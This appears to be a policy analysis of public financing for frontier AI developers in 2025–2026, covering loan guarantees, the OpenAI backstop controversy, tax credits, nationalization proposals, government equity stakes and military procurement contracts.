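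A full guarantee also weakens the market's check on bad projects, because lenders have little reason to study the borrower's plans or cut off its funding. Officials decide who gets a guarantee, taxpayers bear the largest losses, and shareholders keep the profits. Guaranteeing only part of each loan would leave lenders with a reason to monitor the borrower.

Congress accepted poor terms when it backed the first transcontinental railroad. *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (Brookings, 2025) recounts that Congress gave the railroad companies land and 30-year low-interest loans. The companies then borrowed privately against the same assets, and Congress agreed to let the private lenders collect first. It did not create a regulator to stop the railroads from overcharging captive customers until 25 years after the first grants, in 1887. The article argues that any public support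 for AI infrastructure should come with a duty to serve all customers on fair terms. The government has far more bargaining power before it signs a guarantee than afterwards.

### The backstop episode of November 2025

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025, that a backstop could "really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against the same assets, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she said, "Exactly." At the time, OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year.

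Friar retracted the remark that evening, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout. His reason was that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and "if one fails, others will take its place" (Wingrove, *Trump administration rules out AI backstop amid OpenAI uproar*).

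OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted a long denial that day. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers and that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He made an exception for chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. He also thought governments might build their own computing capacity, with cheaper capital, as long as they kept the gains.

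Nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had sent the White House a letter asking for Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. OpenAI also recommended grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) notes that the loans and guarantees were for American makers of electrical equipment such as transformers and cables, so the letter did not contradict Altman's denial. The tax credit, however, would have subsidized data centers directly. In March, OpenAI had asked in more general terms for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure.

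Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, thought the denials left too much open. In a November 18 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she asked Sacks and the president's science adviser five questions:

1. What help did they plan to give AI companies?
2. Should the chip tax credit go to companies like OpenAI?
3. Should the Defense Production Act support such companies?
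4. Had officials met with AI companies about a backstop?
5. Had anyone prepared plans for one, whether explicit or implicit?

Warren asked Sacks for answers by December 1. In a second letter on January 28, Warren (2026) told Altman that Sacks had still not replied. She pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not for the industry, and that OpenAI would benefit greatly from an industry-wide program. She asked him how much a guarantee would save OpenAI in interest and whether the company would share the gains with the public. In both letters she called guarantees important tools but objected to taxpayers taking the risk while executives and investors got the reward.

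Her most serious accusation was that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have no choice but to save it. The evidence for this is weak, because any developer that expected demand to exceed its computing capacity would have signed similar contracts. But the contracts make a rescue more tempting, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

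### The tax credit

An investment tax credit lets a company subtract part of a project's cost from its tax bill. Under the chip credit, a company that owes too little tax can take the difference in cash. If the whole $100 billion data center qualified at 35%, the government would pay $35 billion and investors would finance the other $65 billion. At the unguaranteed rate of 13.4%, that financing would cost $8.7 billion a year. This is slightly more than financing with the guarantee appears to cost at first, but less than it costs once shareholders demand a 31% return.

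The credit would cost taxpayers $35 billion even if the data center succeeded, compared with an expected $8 billion for the guarantee. But taxpayers would owe nothing more if it failed, and lenders would still have a reason to be careful. The bigger drawback, as with grants, is that the credit would also go to data centers that companies were building anyway. If half of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft's capital spending in 2026 had qualified, the credit would have cost about $128 billion, as much relative to the economy as the Apollo program at its peak.

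Congress has not expanded the chip credit to cover data centers, and by late 2026 the credit was about to run out, because factories have to begin construction by December 31, 2026, to qualify. *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* (Leddy) describes bills that would add semiconductor materials and factories in space, but none for data centers. On November 19, a Republican and a Democratic senator proposed extending the credit for five years, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). Their bill was in committee at the end of the month.

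Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, argues that even the existing credit subsidizes data centers and that the easiest way to end that subsidy is to let the credit expire. Data centers do buy many of the chips that subsidized factories make, but how much they benefit depends on whether chipmakers pass on their savings. Chipmakers have little reason to do so while chips are scarce.

### Spending in the expectation of rescue

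The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies, where a firm that lost money could usually count on a subsidy, a tax break or a new loan. Around 1980 he named this expectation of rescue the soft budget constraint. Managers of such firms pay less attention to costs and keep asking to expand, because growth raises their standing and losses rarely close the firm. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cover its spending from its revenue and what investors are willing to provide.

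Moral hazard is the more general tendency to take greater risks when somebody else will bear part of the loss. A formal guarantee can cause it, but so can a mere expectation of help. Suppose a developer is considering a contract that has a probability p of gaining G and otherwise loses L. If it expects the government to cover the loss with probability q, its expected gain is:

pG − (1 − p)(1 − q)L

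With a 40% chance of gaining $25 billion and a 60% chance of losing $20 billion, the contract has an expected loss of $2 billion, so the developer should refuse it. But if the developer sees more than a one-in-six chance that a rescue would cover the full $20 billion loss, it should sign.

Governments seldom rescue shareholders in full. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in September 2008, it took almost 80% of the company, while AIG's lenders and trading partners got their money. An expected rescue therefore mainly makes debt cheaper. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed for decades at rates close to the government's own, although they had to tell lenders that the government did not guarantee their debt. In 2008 the government took control of both companies, and their ordinary lenders lost nothing.

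OpenAI's difficulty in raising money in the autumn of 2026 suggests that its shareholders did not expect the government to protect them. Lenders to the companies that build its data centers might have thought government protection more likely.

### Whether the government would really refuse

A government has good reason to announce that it will never rescue AI companies, because investors are more careful when they don't expect a rescue. But once a large developer is failing, the careless investments have already been made, and officials see only the damage that a rescue could prevent. Investors know this in advance, so they may not believe the announcement.

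Officials faced that choice with the banks in 2008. In March, the Federal Reserve helped another bank buy the failing Bear Stearns. In September, officials let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and a day later they rescued AIG. On September 29 the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund, and the American stock market fell almost 9%. Congress approved the fund four days later. The Treasury eventually got back more than the roughly $245 billion it put into banks, but lenders to banks had learned that the government might reverse a refusal within a week.

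Sacks argues that rivals would take a failed developer's place, and in this respect AI companies do differ from banks. A bank's failure can make depositors withdraw their money from other banks, whereas a developer's failure sends its customers to its competitors. If OpenAI failed because rivals had better models, those rivals would also need more compute. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity in 2026 and might have been willing to rent OpenAI's data centers, perhaps at a lower price. Some lenders and suppliers would lose money, but the industry would carry on.

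The argument fails if demand for AI falls short everywhere, because all five developers would then be in trouble at once. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, West (2026) told the Senate's banking committee in June how such losses could spread. OpenAI alone had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft, and many of its suppliers had similar contracts with one another. Technology companies also borrow through separate legal entities whose debts do not appear in the companies' own accounts, so outsiders cannot easily tell who would bear the losses. West cites a forecast that AI companies would issue more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. If lenders lost half of that, their losses would roughly equal what the Treasury put into banks after 2008.

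Sacks acknowledged the wider danger later in November 2025. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* quotes him as writing that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". He soon added that he still opposed bailouts, according to Stocktwits' *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*. If the recession came because companies stopped building data centers, paying their old debts would not end it. The government would also have to restart construction, which would mean paying for new data centers.

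National security gives officials another reason to step in. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thinks public money is the "natural endpoint" if leaders consider the AI race with China existential. Here, too, Sacks's reply is convincing if one developer fails but much weaker if they all do.

Public money might be spent without anyone in Washington deciding to spend it. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that many of the private lenders behind AI projects have parent companies that also own life insurers, which take on some of the risky loans. If such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. Other insurers finance those funds, but many states let them deduct the cost from their taxes. Developers would receive none of this money, but the arrangement may make their lenders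 less careful.

Political opposition makes a refusal more believable than the economics alone would. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive campaign group, urges Democrats to rule out public funds under any circumstances in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). On the right, Horowitz accuses Republicans of leading a return to "too big to fail" in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026). But Congress paid for the bank rescues even though voters disliked them. Sacks had left his post by June 2026, and his promise does not bind his successors.

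The best way for a government to make its refusal to rescue a developer believable is probably to reduce the harm of a failure beforehand, so that no one has to rely on its promises. Regulators could require companies to disclose debts held in separate entities, limit how much banks and insurers lend against a single developer's contracts, and plan how customers would move to another model.

### Nationalizing developers that investors reject

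A government could also take over a company and let its shareholders lose everything. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), computer security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose this for both developers if they fail in the financial markets.

Schneier and Sanders think investors may well give up on the two companies. Frontier models are expensive and lose their value within months, the best ones perform much alike, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly behind. But a great many people use the products and would miss them. Schneier and Sanders conclude that the companies could be worthless to shareholders and still valuable to the public.

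The plan would split each company in two. Government laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and regulated local or regional utilities would run the data centers. The laboratories could publish their models, refuse advertising and train only on properly licensed data. They would also save money and electricity by no longer training ever larger competing models. Executives and investors would get no payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries.

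The distinction between profit and public value is sound, since competition passes much of a model's benefit on to customers. But Schneier and Sanders also argue that good substitutes are available for free, and if so, customers would lose little if a developer closed. Their argument is stronger if the free models depend on the leading developers' research and would stop improving without it.

The plan would also be expensive. In 2026 the two companies were together spending about $74 billion a year on compute, more than a third of all federal research and development spending, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. User fees would cover some of the cost, and fewer training runs would reduce it.

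The compute commitments are harder to deal with. If the government bought a developer before bankruptcy, it would take over contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If it waited, the developer could use bankruptcy law to abandon many of them, but the losses would fall on the suppliers and lenders whose distress makes a rescue tempting. Schneier and Sanders rule out a payout for investors but do not say what should happen to these creditors.

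Staff could leave as well. Warren cites a report that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee. Schneier and Sanders accept that some people would quit, but doubt that the remaining private laboratories could afford such salaries. Google could still pay them from its advertising profits. The government might own models that would soon be out of date, without the people who knew how to build the next ones.

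Sacks opposes nationalization altogether. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that he warned against it in June while attacking a different plan, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the government shares in AI companies. A public laboratory would also answer to the administration in office, which could use it for surveillance or propaganda as easily as for the public good. Schneier and Sanders rely on congressional oversight to prevent that.

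By early December 2026, more than three months after the proposal appeared, investors had not rejected either company. If nationalization became official policy, investors in a struggling developer would face the risk of losing everything just when the developer most needed more money. Some would refuse to invest, which could cause the failure that Schneier and Sanders want the government to prepare for.

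## Government shareholdings in AI companies

A government can become a shareholder in a healthy developer as well as a failing one. Whether its stake helps pay for the next model depends on how it gets the shares. If the company issues new shares and sells them to the government, the company receives the money. If the government buys existing shares from employees or early investors, the sellers receive the money. If the company donates the shares, no money changes hands.

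Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. At that valuation, 5% of the company is worth about $62.5 billion. If OpenAI sold the state new shares for that sum, OpenAI could pay for three of the hypothetical $20 billion models in the earlier example. The state would own slightly less than 5%, because the cash would make the company more valuable. If OpenAI donated 5% instead, the other shareholders' stake would fall in value to about $1.19 trillion, and OpenAI would gain no money for its next model.

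Buying shares also puts public money at risk, because taxpayers would lose the $62.5 billion if the developer failed. They would lose no money if a donated stake became worthless. The main American proposals of 2026 would have companies give up shares without payment, which would change who profits from frontier models more than who pays for them.

### The 2026 proposals

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares on behalf of citizens. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the plan, under which the fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns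 directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the first shares would come from. Altman had elsewhere suggested taxing companies above a certain size 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares.

President Trump took up the idea on June 5, telling reporters that the public could become a partner in AI companies. Axios' *Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying "It would make 'em rich" and reports that industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on June 18. News broke on July 2 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes those talks as very preliminary.

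| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% of OpenAI, with other developers giving a similar stake | 50% of companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales |
| How the state gets the shares | Donation | One-time tax paid in shares |
| Votes | Not settled | Yes, cast by a seven-member commission |
| Use of returns | Possibly investment accounts for households | Payments to the public, health care, education and housing |
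| New money for developers | None | None |
| Status in early December 2026 | No agreement announced | Not passed |

Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do with any shares the government received. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund run by a national government. The Treasury already accepts large gifts of stock for the accounts, but only from publicly traded companies (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*), so OpenAI shares could not be donated this way before the company's public offering.

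Few other developers were interested. Semafor reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unreceptive, and Nvidia's chief executive said the White House had not talked to him about it. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to a source cited in The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026). Anthropic (2026) did propose investment accounts for all working-age adults, funded partly with shares in AI companies. It mentioned sovereign wealth funds only as one option if unemployment reached an "unprecedented" level, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic AI Disruptions* (2026).

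Sanders's bill would change the industry far more than a 5% donation. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, as Sanders acknowledged in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

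The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total for it to receive $350 billion. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to invest in 2026. Anthropic's part, at its $1.5 trillion offering price, would be $75 billion a year, which is more than its revenue. Such dividends would leave the company nothing for research. A more realistic fund would pay the public very little until the developers became much more profitable.

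Companies with both AI and other businesses would also have to separate them within 90 days, according to a summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A separate Gemini company would lose at least the advertising profits that now help pay for Google's models, and would have to persuade outside investors to fund its next model.

### The Intel precedent

The US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 at $20.47 a share. It paid with $8.9 billion that Intel had been due to receive as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chip factories to the United States. The administration therefore needed no new money from Congress, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) notes.

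For Intel's other shareholders, the deal was closer to a donation than a sale, because they gave up about a tenth of the company for money they had expected Intel to receive without giving up any shares. Intel did benefit from receiving $5.7 billion of the money sooner than planned and no longer having to meet the construction milestones attached to it.

The shares came with little formal power. The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most questions. It can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip manufacturing business.

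By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios. That would make the government's $8.9 billion stake worth about $44 billion. Other chip stocks also rose sharply, so the government's stake may have had little to do with the rise, and the gain is unrealized until the government sells. But if the government had paid the grants without taking shares, taxpayers would have had no claim on the gain.

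The government's stake in Intel did not deter private investors. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in the company less than a month later, at a higher price per share than the government had paid. Nvidia wanted to develop chips jointly with Intel, but it also needed export licenses from the government, so its decision is weak evidence of what an ordinary investor would do.

The US government has since repeated the approach many times, and the Council on Foreign Relations counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in grants in return for shares (Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The government can also get power over a company without a large shareholding. U.S. Steel, for example, gave it a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures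 and some other decisions (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*).

Frontier AI developers are much more expensive than Intel. The $8.9 billion that bought 9.9% of Intel would buy 0.7% of OpenAI at its November valuation, and the whole $26.7 billion would buy about 2%. An existing law also already provided money for Intel, whereas Axios expects a deal with AI developers to require an act of Congress, even if the companies donated the shares.

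### Sharing the gains with the public

Supporters of public stakes argue that the public has already contributed to AI and will suffer some of its harms. Sanders's office says AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, and threatens their jobs. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans wanted AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund.

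A 5% stake would not pay for much. Stakes of 5% in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $150 billion at the companies' November valuations, or roughly $440 per American. If a fund paid out 4% of that each year, each American would get about $18 a year. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, is paying each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026.

The stake might also pay least when many workers have lost their jobs and most need the money. If competition keeps the price of AI low, developers could earn little even as AI replaces workers, and the gains would go to the companies that use it. A fund holding only developers' shares would miss those gains. OpenAI's proposal handles this better than Sanders's bill because its fund would also invest in companies that adopt AI. But if developers donate their own shares, the fund would have to sell some of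 them to buy shares in those companies.

The government could tax AI companies instead of owning shares in them. It already takes 21% of corporate profits, a much larger share than a 5% stake would give it, and receives the money even when a company pays no dividends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding income support with taxes on relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains, according to Roll Call. Shares in a fast-growing company have one advantage over a profit tax, which is that their value can rise long before the company reports a taxable profit. The state could benefit from that rise by selling the shares, but Sanders's bill would forbid it from doing so.

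### The regulator as shareholder

Critics worry that a government with shares in a developer will regulate it too gently. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warns in the Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* that officials would start to care more about the investment's return than about protecting the public. Axios makes the same point about OpenAI, where a government shareholder would gain or lose from its own decision to limit a model's release.

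A small stake would give the government little direct financial reason to avoid policies that lower an AI company's value. The export controls of June 2026 briefly reduced Anthropic's implied value by about $36 billion. If the government had owned 5% of the company, it would have lost $1.8 billion on paper, about as much as it spends in two hours. With the 50% stake in Sanders's bill, it would have lost $18 billion.

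Politics could strengthen the temptation. If millions of families held OpenAI shares in Trump Accounts, a shutdown would reduce their balances, and a president who had promised to make them rich might hesitate to order one. Paying the returns directly to citizens makes a stake popular, but it could also make the company harder to regulate.

The government already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, such as banks and drugmakers, because it taxes their profits. Since the same tax rate applies to all companies, it gains nothing when one takes customers from another. It would gain from such a shift if it held a stake in only one AI developer. If the state owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, its stake would grow by $5 billion whenever $100 billion of value moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Officials can influence such shifts through export licenses, government contracts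 and permits for data centers.

Equal stakes in all developers would remove this reason to favor one of them, which is a good argument for OpenAI's wish that others match its offer. They would also give the state a reason to want less competition. In the earlier example, two rival developers each earn $5 billion if both build a new model and $15 billion if neither does. A state with 5% of both would get $0.5 billion if they both built one and $1.5 billion if neither did. It might welcome rules that slowed the race, including ones that made models safer, but it might also protect the existing developers against start-ups and free models.

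The fear that officials would interfere in business decisions is justified, but they can also interfere without owning shares. President Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign two weeks before the government agreed to take its stake. In June 2026 officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although the government owned none of the company. Sanders wants the government to hold a stake so that it can intervene. His commission would have a duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and would use its votes to block decisions it considered harmful.

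Sanders's plan would give the commission half the votes at every large developer, so it could probably stop a model that investors wanted to fund, although special shares, such as the one Anthropic's founders hold, would complicate this. The commission would have no new money to offer, so private investors would still have to fund any model it allowed, and it could not get a model built that they refused to pay for.

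### Nonvoting shares and independent funds

Nonvoting shares would stop officials from using shareholder votes to run a company, but they would also defeat Sanders's purpose. They would not discourage soft regulation or favoritism, because a nonvoting share gains as much value as a voting one when officials help the company.

An independent fund can do more to separate the regulator from the shares. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund under rules set by parliament and the finance ministry. The fund invests only abroad and may own no more than 10% of the voting shares in any company. Norwegian officials have little power to raise the value of the fund's holdings, since other governments regulate nearly all of those companies. Norway holds its two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor outside the fund, so the fund's rules do not resolve the conflict between regulating that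 company and owning it.

Alaska's fund also began with oil revenue, which it invests in a broad range of assets around the world. A fund of shares in American AI developers would be very different, because its value would depend on a few companies that the federal government would regulate. Independent managers could refuse to lobby officials for the companies, but the officials would still know what the fund owned and whom it paid.

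Selling the AI shares gradually and buying a broad range of investments would answer the critics better, but buyers would be hard to find. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. A fund trying to sell $62.5 billion of OpenAI shares would compete with OpenAI for the same investors, and OpenAI might have to accept a lower price for the shares it sold to pay for its next model. A slow sale after the public offering would do less harm, but the conflict of interest would last longer.

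Independence also depends on who can dismiss the managers and spend the returns. Sanders's commissioners would need Senate confirmation, and no more than four of the seven could belong to one party. But in 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, also a bipartisan body, before their terms had ended. According to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026), the parties will probably disagree about the money as well, with Democrats favoring public services and Republicans tax cuts. Alaska's government uses its fund, which has existed since 1976, to support the state budget as well as to pay dividends.

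### What other investors would pay

If nothing else changes, a 5% donation lowers the value of everyone else's shares by 5%, but it need not make the next model a less attractive investment. Suppose a model has a net present value of $1 billion. After the donation, private shareholders receive 95% of that gain, but they also bear only 95% of the cost. They should still want the company to build the model, as long as they believe the state won't ask for more.

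A donation could leave private shareholders better off. In the earlier example, a 5% yearly chance that the state would permanently take a model off the market reduced the value of its profits from $19.85 billion to $18.53 billion. If giving the state a 5% stake removed that risk, private shareholders would keep profits worth $18.86 billion. They would break even if the risk fell only to about 1.3% a year. The donation would then work like an insurance premium. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that developers may be looking for insurance against regulation.

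The timing of OpenAI's offer fits this suspicion, since the news came six days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. But Altman had been suggesting a stake since early 2025, long before the delay. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, speaking to Axios, dismissed the proposal as a "political move". In the autumn, investors showed little sign of valuing the prospect of a government stake. They bargained down the price of OpenAI but paid readily for Anthropic, which had not offered a stake, though the two companies' growth rates explain this better.

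A yearly levy paid in shares would discourage investment more than a single donation of shares would. Under Altman's earlier suggestion of 2.5% a year, investors who wanted a 15% return would need the company to earn about 18%. The profits of the $20 billion model would then be worth $19.19 billion to them, and its shortfall would rise from $0.15 billion to $0.81 billion. An occasional demand for shares could have a similar effect. If investors thought there was a 50% chance each year that the state would ask for another 5%, their expected loss would also be 2.5% a year.

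Sanders calls his tax one-time, but each new company would have to pay it on reaching $200 million in yearly AI sales. Suppose investors can put $1 billion into a start-up, with a 10% chance that their shares will be worth $15 billion and a 90% chance of losing everything. Their expected return is $1.5 billion before the tax but $0.75 billion after the tax takes half their shares, so they would refuse to invest. Established developers would already have paid the tax and could raise money from investors who did not expect that loss. A tax meant to limit the power of the largest AI companies could therefore protect them from new competitors.

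Lenders might welcome a government stake even if shareholders did not. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* notes that a government that owns shares in a developer has a direct reason to rescue it, which could lower the developer's borrowing costs. Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one from the ordinary budget.

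## Military procurement

A government that doesn't want shares in a developer can still support it through procurement, which means buying its goods and services. The armed forces are the agency most likely to buy frontier AI on a large scale. In return, taxpayers get a product they can use, whether or not the developer ever makes a profit.

### How a military order changes the investment decision

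A military order adds revenue that is more certain than ordinary sales. The $20 billion model in the earlier example falls $150 million short of breaking even at a 15% cost of capital. To close that gap, ordinary sales would have to bring in another $93 million of gross profit in each of the model's two years. If the Pentagon committed to the purchases in advance, and investors trusted the commitment enough to discount the profit at 5%, $81 million a year would be enough.

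Developers gain less from an order when chips are scarce. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already renting expensive short-term capacity to serve its existing customers. To fill a new military order, it would have had to take computing capacity from other users or rent even more.

Close ties to the military can also put off other customers. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, quotes Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, who thought European companies and governments might prefer a European supplier as AI became a matter of national security.

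The armed forces also want features that few civilian customers would pay for. According to *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, military users need models that run locally, use little power and are secure and reliable. Suppliers may also have to retrain the models on government data as conditions change. An order that covers only the extra cost of these features does not help pay for the next general model unless the developer can reuse the work, for example by selling a more secure model to banks.

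The Pentagon likes to be able to hire a different company to maintain what it has bought. CSIS recounts that the Army turned down a $3.6 billion cheaper bid for a new assault aircraft because the bidder had not fully met the Army's requirements for an open design that other companies could service. The equivalent for AI would be access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a developer that handed them over would be risking its whole commercial business for one customer.

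### Cost-plus, fixed-price and advance purchase

The Pentagon might want a developer to build a special model expected to cost $20 billion. The type of contract would determine who loses money if the work goes badly.

Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the developer's costs and adds a fee, say $2 billion. US law forbids a fee that grows with actual spending, so the developer would still get $2 billion even if costs reached $30 billion. The developer therefore has no direct reason to overspend, but it has little reason to economize. It would also be tempted to charge the government for experiments that mainly improve its commercial models, and auditors would find it hard to distinguish these from work done for the contract.

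Under a fixed-price contract, the developer gets an agreed sum, say $22 billion, and pays for any overrun itself. This encourages the developer to keep costs down, but if it underestimates the work, it can lose a lot of money. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion on an Air Force tanker aircraft it agreed to develop on largely fixed-price terms in 2011. Fixed prices work best when both sides know roughly what the job involves, which is rarely true of a frontier model.

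An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody develops it and it meets a specification. For example, Pfizer paid to develop its Covid-19 vaccine, and the US government agreed in July 2020 to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion once regulators had authorized it.

The promised price has to cover the risk of failure. If the special model takes a year to build and has a 70% chance of meeting the specification, investors who want a 15% return need a price of at least $20 billion × 1.15 / 0.7, or $32.9 billion. The government would have a 70% chance of paying that price, so its expected payment would be $23 billion. This is slightly more than the $22 billion it would expect to pay under the cost-plus contract, but it would pay a year later.

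| | Cost-plus | Fixed price | Advance purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays if the model costs $20 billion and works | $22 billion | $22 billion | $32.9 billion |
| Government pays if it costs $30 billion and works | $32 billion | $22 billion | $32.9 billion |
| Government pays if it costs $20 billion and fails | $22 billion | Nothing, if it recovers its advances | Nothing |
| Who pays for the work at first | Government | Developer, often with government advances | Developer and its investors |

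The commitment also uses what the developer knows. A developer that privately puts its chance of success at 50% would need $46 billion, so it would turn down an offer of $32.9 billion. Under a cost-plus contract, it would take the job anyway.

Cost-plus contracts come closest to overriding the market, because officials choose the developer, supply the money, bear the loss and can cancel the work. With an advance purchase commitment, investors still decide whether to build the model, but officials influence that decision through the price they offer and the specification they set.

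The government may not keep a promise to buy. Agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't approved, and most federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience. If it cancels, it pays for work already done but not for the profit the supplier expected. For investors, a military order is therefore less certain than the government's debt.

### A buyer without rivals

A market with a single or dominant buyer is a monopsony. The buyer can push prices down, and sellers that expect this may not invest.

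Suppose a developer could adapt a model to the military's isolated classified networks for $2 billion. The finished version would be worth $4 billion to the Pentagon, and supplying it would cost another $0.5 billion, so the project would create $1.5 billion of value. The developer needs a price of at least $2.5 billion to cover its costs. But once it has spent the $2 billion, it will accept anything above $0.5 billion, because no one else wants the product. If the developer expects the two sides to settle halfway between $0.5 billion and $4 billion, at $2.25 billion, it won't start the project, because it would lose $0.25 billion.

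Economists call this the hold-up problem. The Pentagon loses too, because it never gets a product it would have paid $3 billion for. It can solve the problem by agreeing to a price before the developer invests. Civilian demand also helps. If selling the same adaptation to banks and hospitals would earn the developer $0.5 billion in profit, the developer would come out $0.25 billion ahead even if the Pentagon bargained hard.

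A developer can also exploit the armed forces. Once they have built their systems around one model, replacing it is slow and expensive, so the developer can raise its price or change its terms. CSIS suggests that open models, whose weights anyone can download, might reduce this dependence because several companies could compete to maintain the systems built on them. The Pentagon can also buy from several developers, though each then gets a smaller order and has less reason to invest in military features.

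The Pentagon competes with millions of other customers for general-purpose models, so it is far from a monopsonist in that market. It dominates demand only for military features. If the government barred developers from selling their most capable models to civilians, the armed forces and intelligence agencies might be the main buyers left, and investors would have to rely on their goodwill.

### What the Pentagon spends

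In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded agreements to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department could spend up to that amount on each without a new agreement, but it was not obliged to spend any of it. When it announced OpenAI's award, it had set aside just under $2 million, or about 1% of the limit. It may have added more later.

The gap can be even wider in larger deals. In August 2025, the Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years with Palantir, whose military software runs on other companies' models, but it did not promise to spend that much. Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for AI at the time, since OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering them a year's access for $1. Both companies presumably hoped for larger sales later.

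Defense budgets for AI are much bigger than these contracts, but most of the money goes to other things. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the first to list autonomy separately, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy, including about $9.4 billion for drones and other remotely operated aircraft. Much of that is for airframes, engines and sensors. The department's planned contribution to the Genesis Mission is mainly for research. Demand for frontier models may well grow. Buntz reports that President Trump signed a directive in June 2026 to get the most advanced AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

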